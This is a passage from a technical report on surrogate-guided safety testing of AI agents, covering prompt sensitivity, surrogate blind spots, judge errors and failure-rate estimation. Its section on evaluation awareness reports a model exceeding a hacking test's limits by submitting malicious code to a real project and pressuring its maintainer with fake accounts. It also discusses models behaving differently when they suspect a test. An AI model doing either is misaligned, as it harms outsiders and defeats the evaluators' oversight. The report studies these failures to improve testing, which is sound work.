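The largest differences come from older models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites differences of up to 76 percentage points in LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy from prompt formatting alone. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Trivial formatting changes can cause such differences. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) lists capitalization, spacing and numbering style among the changes that matter.

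Newer models still have the problem, though the measured effects are smaller. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that meaning-preserving changes lowered average performance by up to about 21%. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by roughly 2%. The paper describes the sensitivity of frontier models as similar in kind to that of smaller open models.

An average accuracy loss of 2% is a small change for a surrogate to model, but the average can hide many individual changes that cancel out. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore counts the questions that a rewording turns from right to wrong separately from those it turns from wrong to right. In one example, the correct answer stays at 188 mm, but after a change of sentence structure Microsoft's Phi-4 replies that it doesn't have enough information. A surrogate that predicts results for individual prompts has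 to account for each of these flips.

Embeddings make these flips especially hard to predict, because they place rewordings close together by design. For two wordings with a cosine similarity of 0.98, a kernel with an embedding length-scale of 0.5 and a signal variance of 0.0625 gives a correlation of 0.92. If the agent scores 0 on the first wording, the upper 95% limit for the second is only 0.19, so the search will probably never run the second.

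Over larger distances, there is better evidence that similar prompts behave alike. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) found that prompts with similar embeddings tended to perform similarly on a test of sarcasm detection, although slight changes sometimes made a large difference. *SAGE* (2026) measured how quickly the similarity fades. It modeled the correlation between two prompts' accuracies as

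exp(−(1 − cosine)/a)

This is the squared-exponential kernel for embeddings, with a in place of ℓ². The range a was 0.66 on the FiNER task and 0.17 to 0.18 on two others, including the AppWorld agent tasks. The corresponding length-scales ℓ are 0.81 and about 0.42. For two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the correlation is 0.86 on FiNER but about 0.56 on the other two tasks. A length-scale taken from one task could therefore be badly wrong for another.

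These estimates probably overstate how smoothly accuracy varies across prompts. Each accuracy is an average over many questions, and an optimizer had kept the 58 to 96 prompts per task because they worked well. The formula also fixes the correlation at 1 for a distance of zero, so it can't represent a sudden change between nearly identical prompts.

All of this evidence is about ability, not safety. *EvalSafetyGap* calls wording effects in safety tests a concern that still needs testing. An agent might follow a rule more or less consistently than it answers a hard question.

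Testers can check this with little extra work. They can run six wordings five times each, instead of one wording 30 times, and enter the average as the configuration's score. The differences between wordings then count as noise, and the average should vary more smoothly with the other settings. But an average can hide a failure. If one wording makes the agent break the rule every time and the other five never do, the score is 0.17, well below the threshold. The tester should therefore keep the result for each wording and repeat any that stands out.

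## Failures missed because of the inputs, past results or scoring

A surrogate's predictions depend on the inputs and scores the tester supplies. If these are wrong or incomplete, the search can miss failures even with the right length-scale, and more runs may not help.

### Different configurations with the same inputs

A surrogate makes the same prediction for any two configurations with the same inputs. Testers can accidentally give different configurations the same inputs. Many text encoders read only the beginning of a long text, so two office-agent prompts that differ only in the 150th document can have identical embeddings. Reducing embeddings to a few dimensions can also make distinct embeddings identical.

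Suppose two such prompts score 0 and 0.8, with a signal variance of 0.0625, a noise variance of 0.003 and a prior mean of 0. The Gaussian process treats the scores as two measurements of the same quantity. It predicts 0.39 for both prompts, with an upper 95% limit of 0.47. If the failure threshold is 0.5, the surrogate rates both prompts as safe, including the one that failed.

The problem shows up in the leave-one-out residuals, which are each close to 0.8 in size, about ten times the model's standard deviation. A tester who sees two such residuals at almost the same inputs should look for a difference that the inputs don't capture.

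### A model's belief that it is being tested

An omitted cause is much harder to notice if it stays the same in every test run, because then it produces no large residuals. For language models, one such cause can be the model's belief that it is being tested.

Suppose the office agent breaks the rule in 80% of attempts when it believes the session is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test attempts but only 5% of real sessions, it will break the rule in 8% of test attempts and 76% of real sessions. More test runs would only reduce the surrogate's uncertainty around the 8% figure.

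Evidence that this matters for current models comes from July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model took actions outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

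*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3% of runs, and the later Opus 5.5 never did.

The newer Anthropic models also suspected a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in its written reasoning in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. A surrogate fitted to Opus 5.5's results would predict a score near 0 for every scenario, whichever explanation is right.

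A model that believes its targets are imaginary may instead attack more readily than it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32% on the same measure could be too high.

Correcting for a model's belief that it is being tested requires knowing how strongly that belief affects its behavior. In an audit of the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

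A tester could adapt the two-model method used for crashed runs to handle cases where the agent suspects a test. One surrogate would predict whether the agent will suspect a test, and the other would predict the score using only attempts where it didn't. This needs many attempts when suspicion is common. If the agent suspects a test in 90% of attempts, only about three out of 30 can be used to fit the second surrogate.

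It is also difficult to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test while working, but when asked afterwards, it said in 45% of answers that the purpose was at least partly to test alignment. The question may have prompted some of those answers, and neither rate reliably measures what the model believed during the run.

Testers can also turn the suspected cause into a setting and vary it. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar when they replayed the July attack in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent carried forward, adding up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it attacked in every sample even with all 16. Only an explicit instruction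 not to attack made a large difference, reducing attacks to three in 25.

Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer would have been a poor input for the surrogate, because they were a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaved. The number of edits would have been no better, because it had no effect on the attacks. Varying it was still useful, since the result makes it less likely that Mythos 5 attacked merely because it lacked information.

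### Items that every earlier model passed

Borrowing results from earlier models creates a blind spot of its own. ProEval's score features record how far each earlier model's score on an item was from the average. If every earlier model passed, all the scores and their average are 0, so every feature is 0. The consequences follow from the formulas:

1. The kernel is a dot product of features, so the item's kernel value is 0 with every item, including itself.
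2. The prediction is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of those kernel values. Both are 0, so the prediction stays at 0 whatever the new model does elsewhere.
3. The variance starts at the item's kernel value with itself, which is 0, and stays there.
4. ProEval's rule for finding failures discards the item for any β, because mean(x) + β sd(x) is 0 and therefore below the threshold.

ProEval's rule for estimating the average score doesn't select the item either, since a run there would reduce the variance by nothing.

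The table shows four invented scenarios for the office agent, with three earlier models, a threshold of 0.5 and β = 1. Each feature is the difference from the average, divided by √2. The last column is the value ProEval's rule gives each scenario before the new model's first run.

| Scenario | Earlier scores | Features | Prediction | Variance | Rule's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 1, 0, 0 | 0.47, −0.24, −0.24 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
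| Invoices | 1, 1, 0 | 0.24, 0.24, −0.47 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Travel | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Discarded |
| Outage | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the new model breaks the rule only in the travel scenario. The search runs payroll and invoices, and both pass. With a noise variance of 0.01, the predictions for those two fall to almost 0, but travel stays at 0 and outage stays at 1. The travel and outage predictions are both wrong, yet each has a standard deviation of 0. The outage error arises because an item that every earlier model failed also has features that are all zero. The selection rule gives outage no priority, even though it looks like the most certain failure in the pool.

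Running the travel scenario anyway would show the tester the failure but wouldn't correct the surrogate. The prediction would still be 0, because the formula would treat the failure as noise.

This can affect most of a pool. If six earlier models each fail 3% of the items, at least 82% of the items have no failures. Huang and colleagues' covariance plots omit questions on which all the models agreed, so they don't show how common such questions are.

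ProEval's failure-discovery experiments used text features instead, so an item that every earlier model passed still starts with some variance, and a failure on a similar item can raise its failure prediction. However, the tuned version learns from earlier models' scores, so it can still give low failure predictions to the kinds of items those models passed.

A tester who wants to keep score features could add a text kernel to them. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each item's record would also help, and would raise the prior mean for the travel scenario from 0 to 1/5. With a text kernel of variance 0.0625, the scenario's upper 95% limit would then be 0.69, so a search with β = 1.96 would keep it as a candidate.

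### Earlier models that fail differently

Past results can also make predictions worse than having no past results, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Huang and colleagues estimated each model's failure rate on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, from 1% of the questions, or about 13. The table shows the average error for random sampling and the error with score features:

| Model tested | Random sampling | Score features |
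|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.063 | 0.298 |

For Gemma 3 12B, the estimate was off by 30 percentage points, almost five times the error of random sampling. With randomly chosen questions and the same score features, the error averaged 0.323 and varied by only 0.022 over five repetitions. A tester who repeated the estimate to check it would therefore have been reassured by similar wrong answers. With raw text features, the error was only 0.014.

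To guard against this, ProEval uses past results only from earlier models in the new model's group, and abstains if there are fewer than three. Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell outside the main group when SVAMP, another set of math problems, was the reference benchmark for the grouping.

The rule abstained on 17 of 78 combinations of model and benchmark. The average error was 0.027 on the other 61, compared with 0.039 on all 78 when the filter ran without abstaining. These averages imply an error of about 0.08 on the 17 it abstained on, so the rule does pick out unreliable estimates.

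The evidence for the filter itself is weaker. Without the filter, using every earlier model gave an average error of 0.028 on all 78 cases. The filtered method's average error was 0.027, but this excludes the 17 cases where it abstained. Its median error was 0.011, against 0.013 without the filter. A fair comparison would need the unfiltered method's error on the same 61 cases.

Filtering also tends to produce more items with zero features, because fewer and more similar models are more likely to agree. Adding a weaker model would reduce the number of these items but increase the risk of negative transfer. A tester looking for new kinds of failure should use past results to set the starting predictions, but leave enough variance for the new model's results to override them.

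### Failures outside the candidate pool

The people or models that write the candidate pool determine which failures a search can find. Afkanpour and colleagues used o4-mini to choose the topics, write the problems, solve them and check the solutions. The search can't test topics that o4-mini didn't propose. The check also removes problems that o4-mini failed to solve, which probably include some of the hardest, so the pool is poorly suited to finding the limits of a model stronger than o4-mini.

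Generating tests during the search only partly removes this limit. The version of ProEval that assigns topics can take them from groups of questions already in the pool, and in that case it writes new questions on existing topics. The failure rate also depends partly on which model writes the questions. In one version, 41.5% of the StrategyQA-style questions written by GPT-5 made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail, compared with 26.3% of those written by Gemma 3 27B.

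Replacing words, as Lee and colleagues did, can reveal a harmful variant of a known question, but not a failure that takes ten turns of conversation to develop.

The AISI attack also depended on conditions that a pool could easily leave out. The agent had access to the real internet and was working from a summary of its earlier attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore began each of their 100 simulated challenges with a summary of failed attempts. A pool of fresh sessions would include no such summaries. Starting from a summary should also reduce testing costs, since the agent doesn't have to repeat hours of earlier work.

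### Runs that the score gets wrong

A search can run a configuration that triggers a failure and still miss it if the score doesn't measure that kind of failure. In the AISI test, Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data. If the score had recorded only whether Mythos 5 retrieved the data, a surrogate would have learned nothing about attacks on outsiders.

A pass can also mean that the agent tried to break the rule and couldn't. In the simulated challenges, when Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a blocked email service. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of bounds. A pass-or-fail score treats both cases the same, although Mythos 5 would be more dangerous wherever the obstacle is missing.

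Järviniemi and colleagues recorded five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code. A tester could score each run by the last stage it reaches, from 0.2 for the first to 1 for the fifth, with 0 for a run that reaches none. The surrogate could then learn from a partly completed attack, and would predict higher scores for similar configurations where the agent might meet fewer obstacles.

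A judge's mistakes can draw the search toward scenarios that don't really fail. Suppose 1% of runs truly fail, and the judge catches them all but also flags 2% of the passes. In 10,000 random runs, it reports 100 real failures and 198 false ones. A surrogate makes this worse if the false alarms have something in common. For example, if the judge flags every email that mentions a customer, even internal ones, customer-service scenarios will score close to 1 and the search will keep returning to them. Repeating each attempt 30 times won't help, because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

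A real failure scored as a pass lowers the surrogate's predictions for similar configurations, which steers the search away from them.

ProEval's generated tests use the question writer's answer as the answer key. Of the 80 questions checked by hand, 10% had wrong keys, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 19%. Huang and colleagues argue that this matters little because a weaker model will probably fail the questions that a stronger one got wrong.

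That argument doesn't cover all their experiments. GPT-5 failed between 15% and 21% of the guided questions. If 10% of the answer keys were wrong and GPT-5 answered those questions correctly, about half or more of its recorded failures would be false. In another experiment, Gemma 3 27B wrote questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is probably the stronger model. The hand check covered only questions written by Gemini 3 Pro.

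The five math questions that Huang and colleagues print as failures suggest that a search for hard questions also finds defective ones. Besides the two with contradictory conditions, a third asks for the area left over on a rug after adding four square panels but never gives the panels' size. A fourth has an answer of 42.5 jelly beans per bowl, although the number of jelly beans should be whole.

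Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 of their tasks by hand and report strong agreement with the automatic checks. That sample is large enough to detect a high overall error rate, but it averages only about two tasks for each of the 78 capabilities, so a capability whose answer keys are mostly wrong could easily go unnoticed. For instance, o1-mini's 1% score on symmetric polynomials could reflect a problem with answer formats rather than a complete inability to solve the tasks.

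Testers should have a person read some of the runs the judge scored as passes, as well as some it scored as failures. When each run costs $168, a few minutes of reading adds little to the cost.

### Checking whether the failures are skewed

A search that keeps returning to one kind of failure will find less variety than exists. Huang and colleagues report two measures of variety. *Embedding diversity* is based on the determinant of the matrix of similarities between questions, so near-duplicates lower it. *Topic entropy* measures how evenly the questions are spread over topics, with 100% meaning perfectly even.

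| Question set | Method | Embedding diversity | Topic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Surrogate, raw prompt features | 0.71 | 71.9% |
| StrategyQA | Surrogate, tuned prompt features | 0.75 | 65.0% |
| StrategyQA | Random | 1.00 | 68.4% |
| GSM8K | Surrogate, raw prompt features | 0.70 | 75.8% |
| GSM8K | Surrogate, tuned prompt features | 0.73 | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | Random | 1.00 | 67.1% |

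The surrogate's questions had clearly lower embedding diversity, but they were spread more evenly over topics in three of the four comparisons. This may be because the search covered many topics but chose similar questions within each.

Huang and colleagues also average embedding diversity and topic entropy into an overall score, but they halve embedding diversity first, which makes the difference look small. On StrategyQA, the overall score is 0.54 for raw prompt features and 0.59 for random questions. Without the halving, the scores would be 0.71 and 0.84. The halving also limits the overall score to 0.75, although they describe 0.90 or more as the sign of highly distinct failures.

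A bigger limitation is that these figures appear to describe all the questions each method chose, not only the failures. The embedding measure uses 100 questions, but random testing on GSM8K found only about seven failures per 100 runs. The table therefore shows that the search was concentrated, but not that it missed any kind of failure. A good search should be concentrated if a model's failures lie close together.

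To tell the difference, a tester needs a benchmark with complete results. Suppose it contains 100 failures, of which 60 involve unit conversions, 30 involve dates and 10 involve missing information. A search that finds 38, 2 and 0 of these, respectively, finds 40% of the failures overall, but only 7% of the date failures and none of the missing-information failures. Huang and colleagues have full results for their question sets, so they could make this comparison without new runs.

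Lee and colleagues measure variety among the failures themselves by how much wording they share. Because some methods find more failures than others, the researchers draw 100 random subsets of equal size from each method's failures and average the results. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't measure whether the failures have different causes.

The same caution applies to tests written by a language model. On StrategyQA-style questions, the unguided generator had an embedding diversity of 0.57, while the guided versions scored between 0.95 and 1.00. Randomly chosen examples raised diversity to 0.98, so most of the increase came from having examples, whether or not the surrogate picked them.

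### Confident mistakes in earlier research

The same problem occurs in active learning for text classification, in which a classifier helps choose the documents that people label next. In *Performance Thresholding in Practical Text Classification*, Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) call it the *missed cluster effect*. If the first labeled examples contain nothing from a group of relevant documents, the classifier can become confident that the whole group is irrelevant and never select it for labeling. The researchers found no general and efficient way to correct the resulting bias.

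Later researchers called such confident mistakes *unknown unknowns*. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked people to find cases that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more for larger errors. The participants found more confident mistakes than standard testing did. Many were in coherent areas that the classifier had missed completely.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) used a more automatic method. It divided a classifier's confident predictions into groups of similar items, then treated the choice of which group to check as a bandit problem, checking more items in groups where mistakes turned up.

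A tester can do the same with the configurations that a surrogate predicts are safe, by grouping them and running a few from each group. The groups should be based on a different description from the surrogate's, such as scenario type instead of embeddings. Otherwise, a failing configuration that the kernel treats as similar to safe ones will probably be grouped with them. People looking for failures by hand have an advantage here because they can try causes that nobody has included as an input.

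## Estimating failure rates and deciding when to stop

A surrogate-guided search runs most tests on configurations that look likely to fail, so the share of tests that fail is usually far above the system's failure rate. In Moss and colleagues' search, for example, 57% of the tests on a runway detector failed, although the detector's estimated failure rate was 0.58%. To estimate the failure rate from these tests, the tester has to account for how the search chose them.

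### Why simple counting fails

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 configurations, all equally common in real use, and the surrogate flags 100 of them as probable failures. The tester draws 20 configurations at random from the flagged group and 20 from the other 900. Twelve of the 20 flagged configurations fail, as does one of the 20 others.

1. Counting all 40 runs together gives 13/40, or 32.5%.
2. The flagged group fails 60% of the time and makes up 10% of the pool, so it contributes 6 percentage points to the failure rate.
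3. The rest fails 5% of the time and makes up 90% of the pool, so it contributes 4.5 points.
4. The estimated failure rate is therefore 10.5%.

The figure of 32.5% would be right only for a user who spends half of all sessions in flagged configurations.

The same numbers imply about 60 failing configurations in the flagged group and 45 outside it, so the surrogate has flagged little more than half of the failures.

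The estimate of 10.5% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, almost all of which comes from the 900 unflagged configurations. Forty runs drawn at random from the whole pool would have a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the surrogate has barely improved the estimate, even though it helped find 12 failures. Eight flagged runs and 32 unflagged ones would have reduced the standard error to 3.9 points. To estimate a rate, the tester should divide the runs in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results. This often means using most of the runs on configurations that look safe.

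### Importance weighting

Importance weighting extends this correction to cases where every configuration has its own chance of selection. Let p(x) be how often configuration x occurs in real use, q(x) the probability that a draw selects it, and y(x) its result, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimate from n runs is

(1/n) Σ y(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

In the example, suppose each draw has a 50% chance of coming from the flagged group. A flagged configuration then has a weight of 0.001/0.005 = 0.2, and an unflagged one 1.8. The estimate is (12 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/40, which is again 10.5%.

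The method requires the tester to know q and to give some chance of selection to every configuration that might fail. Most acquisition rules violate the second condition because they always run the top-ranked configuration, which leaves every other configuration with no chance at that step. No weight can correct for that. A tester who wants to estimate a failure rate has to choose configurations by a random draw that favors high acquisition values, instead of always running the highest.

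The ideal q would select only failing configurations, in proportion to how often they occur. Renganathan and Booth (2026) show in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that a single run would then give the exact failure rate. They also warn that a poor q can make the estimate more variable than plain random testing. Suppose the surrogate wrongly predicts that a failing configuration is safe, so q selects it 100 times less often than it occurs in real use. A search with 60 runs will probably never draw it. If it does, that one failure adds 100/60 to the estimated failure rate, pushing it above 100%.

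Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prevent such extreme weights by drawing a share α of the runs from the region the surrogate selects and the rest from the operating distribution. The sampling density q(x) is then at least (1 − α)p(x), so no weight p(x)/q(x) can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the runs come from the operating distribution, the largest possible weight is 2.

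They also derive an upper limit on the failure rate that doesn't depend on the surrogate being right. If Z is the average weighted result, V its sample variance, W the largest possible weight and β the accepted chance of error, the limit is

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

In a simulation of cars braking under cruise control, the gap between this limit and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary random testing. But with a few dozen runs, the last term is very large. With W = 2, a 5% chance of error and 60 runs without a failure, the limit is 29%, whereas 60 failure-free runs drawn at random from the operating distribution would give a limit of 4.9%.

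### LURE weights

The basic importance-weighting formula assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. A surrogate search usually doesn't repeat configurations, and its preferences change after every result. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth published weights in 2021 that allow for both, under the name LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator). For a pool of N configurations and a budget of M runs, the weight of run number m is

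v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the search picked that configuration from those still left. The estimate is the average of v times the result.

For the first of 40 runs in the example, a flagged configuration has a weight of 0.23 and an unflagged one has a weight of 1.77. If the search picks every remaining configuration with equal probability, all the weights equal 1. They also equal 1 if the tester runs the entire pool, in which case the estimate is exact.

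LURE is unbiased no matter how poor the surrogate is, as long as every remaining configuration has some chance of being selected at every step. It estimates the plain average over the pool, so the pool has to reflect real use.

Kossen, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth built a method called *active testing* around such weights, also in 2021. It picks items at random, with probability proportional to each item's expected loss, as estimated by a surrogate. In a pass/fail test, the expected loss is the predicted probability of failure.

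### Bayesian quadrature

Bayesian quadrature estimates the average score by averaging the surrogate's predictions over the pool:

estimate = average of mean(x) over all x

variance = average of cov(x, x′) over all pairs x, x′

Estimating the failure rate from the Gaussian process doesn't require random test selection, so it works with any acquisition rule. But the estimate depends on the Gaussian process being right, and failures the model misses directly lower the estimated rate.

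In the two-run example, the predictions for the six document counts average 0.21. With the more sensible signal variance of 0.0625, the standard deviation of that average is 0.09. If the tester changes the prior mean from 0 to 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.33, but the standard deviation stays at 0.09. The standard deviation therefore doesn't account for the choice of prior mean, which here shifts the estimate by 0.12, more than one standard deviation.

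ProEval uses this method. Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate from earlier models' scores is unbiased, but the proof assumes that all the models' scores come from one Gaussian process and that there are far more earlier models than runs. Their experiments used at most 15 earlier models and 7 to 20 runs, so the proof doesn't cover them.

To estimate the share of configurations that fail instead of the average score, the tester can average the predicted probability of reaching the threshold h, Φ((mean(x) − h)/sd(x)), across configurations. Counting measured scores above the threshold can misclassify configurations when the scores are noisy. For example, an office-agent configuration with a true score of 0.45 is a pass, but it will score 0.5 or more in about 36% of 30-attempt runs.

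### Correcting the surrogate's average

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine the surrogate's average with weighted random runs. Each run gives an estimate

(average prediction over the pool) + (y − prediction for this item) / (Nq)

and the final figure is the average of these estimates. The second term corrects the surrogate wherever it was wrong.

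Suppose the surrogate in the 1,000-configuration example predicts 0.5 for every flagged configuration and 0 for the rest. Its average prediction is 5%. Among the flagged runs, which each have a weight of 0.2, 12 failures exceed the prediction by 0.5 and eight passes fall short by 0.5, adding 0.2 × (6 − 4) = 0.4. The one unflagged failure exceeds its prediction by 1 and has a weight of 1.8, so it adds 1.8. Dividing the total of 2.2 by 40 runs gives a correction of 5.5 points. The estimate is again 10.5%, even though the surrogate predicted no failures outside the flagged group.

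Because the average already includes the predicted failures, the runs should go to questions where the prediction is uncertain. If the predicted failure probability p̂ were exactly right, the best rule would choose questions with probability proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)). Wu and colleagues mix this rule with one that helps the surrogate learn faster. They also make a small share of selections uniformly at random, 5% by default, so every question keeps at least 5% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling.

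The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the predictions are. The 95% confidence intervals are only approximate and need many runs to be reliable. A standard inequality that holds for any number of runs would give an interval of ±1.57 after 1,200 runs, which is too wide to be useful for a rate between 0 and 1.

### Savings in active testing of language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used LURE to estimate the average loss of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on text classification. Their surrogate was another language model with a few labeled examples in its prompt, and they never updated it. The surrogate could work well even at a tenth of the target's size.

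Active testing typically cut the squared estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The median reduction in the main experiment was 32%, over budgets of up to 400 labels. This saves a modest number of runs, since squared error under random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs, and random sampling would therefore need about 1.5 times as many to match a 32% cut.

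Standard active testing also reduces only the number of labels needed, because it requires the target model's answer to every item in the pool before it chooses which answers to grade. It doesn't help when the run itself costs $168. Berrada and colleagues therefore tested a version for cases where the correct labels are already known and runs of the target are scarce. It beat random selection on three of four data sets and roughly matched it on the other.

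Wrong labels caused the clearest failure. On a set of sentences from movie reviews, the 70-billion-parameter surrogate chose tests poorly for a target of the same size. Of the 45 sentences on which the target had the highest loss, 75% had the wrong label, and removing the high-loss sentences fixed the problem. This probably happened because a good surrogate predicts almost no loss on a mislabeled sentence and rarely selects it, so when the search does select it, its large loss gets a large weight in the estimate. A judge's mistake on a safety test could distort the estimate in the same way.

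Wu and colleagues report larger savings, but they had far more past data. From results for about 4,400 models on two groups of benchmarks, they used the older half of the models as history and estimated each newer model's accuracy. Their surrogate describes each model and question with a short list of numbers learned from the history. It isn't a kernel method, but the guarantee would also hold with a Gaussian process.

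| Past data available | Random runs that one chosen run was worth |
|---|---|
| All results of about 2,200 earlier models on the same questions | 4 to 5 |
| Results on a different benchmark only | At most 1.32 |
| None, and no other useful information | 1 (no gain expected) |

With full history, the intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as intended. Budgets ranged from 2.5% to 25% of the questions, or 300 to 3,000 runs on the larger benchmark. These results therefore support using the method for cheap, repeated tests of many similar models, but give much less support for using it on a new agent test with 60 runs and no history.

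### ProEval's estimates from 7 to 20 runs

Huang and colleagues did test very small budgets. They estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on nine benchmarks from 1% of the items in each. The table averages the errors over the nine benchmarks:

| What the surrogate used | How the items were chosen | Average error | Benchmarks with a smaller error than random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | At random | 0.067 | – |
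| Earlier models' scores | At random | 0.027 | 9 of 9 |
| Earlier models' scores | By the surrogate | 0.015 | 9 of 9 |
| Tuned text embeddings | At random | 0.056 | 6 of 9 |
| Tuned text embeddings | By the surrogate | 0.073 | 4 of 9 |
| Fixed text embeddings | At random | 0.092 | 1 of 9 |
| Fixed text embeddings | By the surrogate | 0.106 | 2 of 9 |

Adding the earlier models' scores to randomly chosen runs reduced the average error from 0.067 to 0.027, about three quarters of the full improvement. Letting the surrogate choose the runs accounted for the rest. With fixed text embeddings and runs chosen by the surrogate, however, the error was larger than with random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks. Letting the surrogate choose the runs increased the average error with both kinds of embedding.

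Huang and colleagues also tried four versions of active testing at this budget, two of them with LURE weights, using surrogates trained on other models' results. All four had average errors between 0.071 and 0.081, slightly worse than random sampling.

Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an unusually bad case for the fixed embeddings. The same method had a smaller error than random sampling on eight of nine benchmarks for GPT-4o and on seven of nine for GPT-5. It is also unclear how much past data the fixed-embedding version had. Huang and colleagues say its starting predictions came from earlier models, but seven of its nine errors on Gemini 2.5 Flash exactly match those in an experiment they describe as using a neutral starting prediction and no pre-training. If the GPT runs did start from earlier models' averages, their better results would be further evidence that past results matter most.

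Past results can also mislead, as in the earlier cases of negative transfer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version built on earlier scores did worse than random sampling on four of seven benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues' main claim is that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate. The version built on earlier models' scores often came that close after one or two runs. One pass or failure reveals very little about the rate, so the estimate must have been close before testing began. A tester should therefore compare ProEval with quoting the earlier models' average failure rate, which takes no runs. The sample count also stops the first time the estimate comes within one point, even if later samples move it further away.

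### Splitting the budget between learning and estimating

Engineers often use some runs to train the surrogate and save the rest for the estimate. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, give a rule for where to make the split:

1. Draw a large fixed sample of M configurations from the operating distribution. Nobody has to run these yet.
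2. Train the surrogate with runs near the predicted edge of the failure region. After every ten runs, compute r, the share of the sample that it predicts will fail.
3. Stop training when r has changed by less than √(r(1 − r)/M) twice in a row and the search has found at least ten failures.
4. Spend the remaining runs on the sample configurations whose predicted outcome is most uncertain.
5. Update the surrogate. Count the actual failures among the configurations from step 4 and the predicted failures among the rest of the sample, and divide the total by M.

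With a sample of 1,000 and an estimated rate of 10.5%, training would stop once the estimate changed by less than about one percentage point twice in a row.

Booth and Renganathan tested this on four mathematical functions with failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and about 4 in 10,000, using 150 to 600 runs. The method was more accurate than spending the whole budget on training, except on the simplest function. They also applied it to an aircraft wing simulation that takes almost 30 minutes per run. Two repetitions with 500 runs each gave estimated failure rates of 0.0337% and 0.0343%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the true rate.

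The method suits simulators without noise. Booth and Renganathan warn against using noisy results directly in step 5, so the result of a single attempt by an agent can't be used there. The stopping rule also can't detect a blind spot, and step 4 doesn't help because it skips every configuration the surrogate confidently predicts is safe.

They mainly warn that the usual alternative, which uses the surrogate to design q and the remaining runs for importance sampling, can give erroneous results when the number of runs is limited. Its estimates were the most variable in all four of their tests. One reason is that the weights depend on the intended q as well as on the results. Suppose the tester in the 1,000-configuration example had planned to draw 80% of the runs from the flagged group but, by chance, drew 20 from each group. The weights would be 0.125 and 4.5, and the same 13 failures would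 give an estimate of 15% instead of 10.5%. Calculating each group's failure rate separately avoids this problem.

A weighted estimate can also be exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs that small language models produce on fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the output, so it returned zero. Another method, which works on the models' internal activations, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. In safety testing, underestimating a failure rate is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

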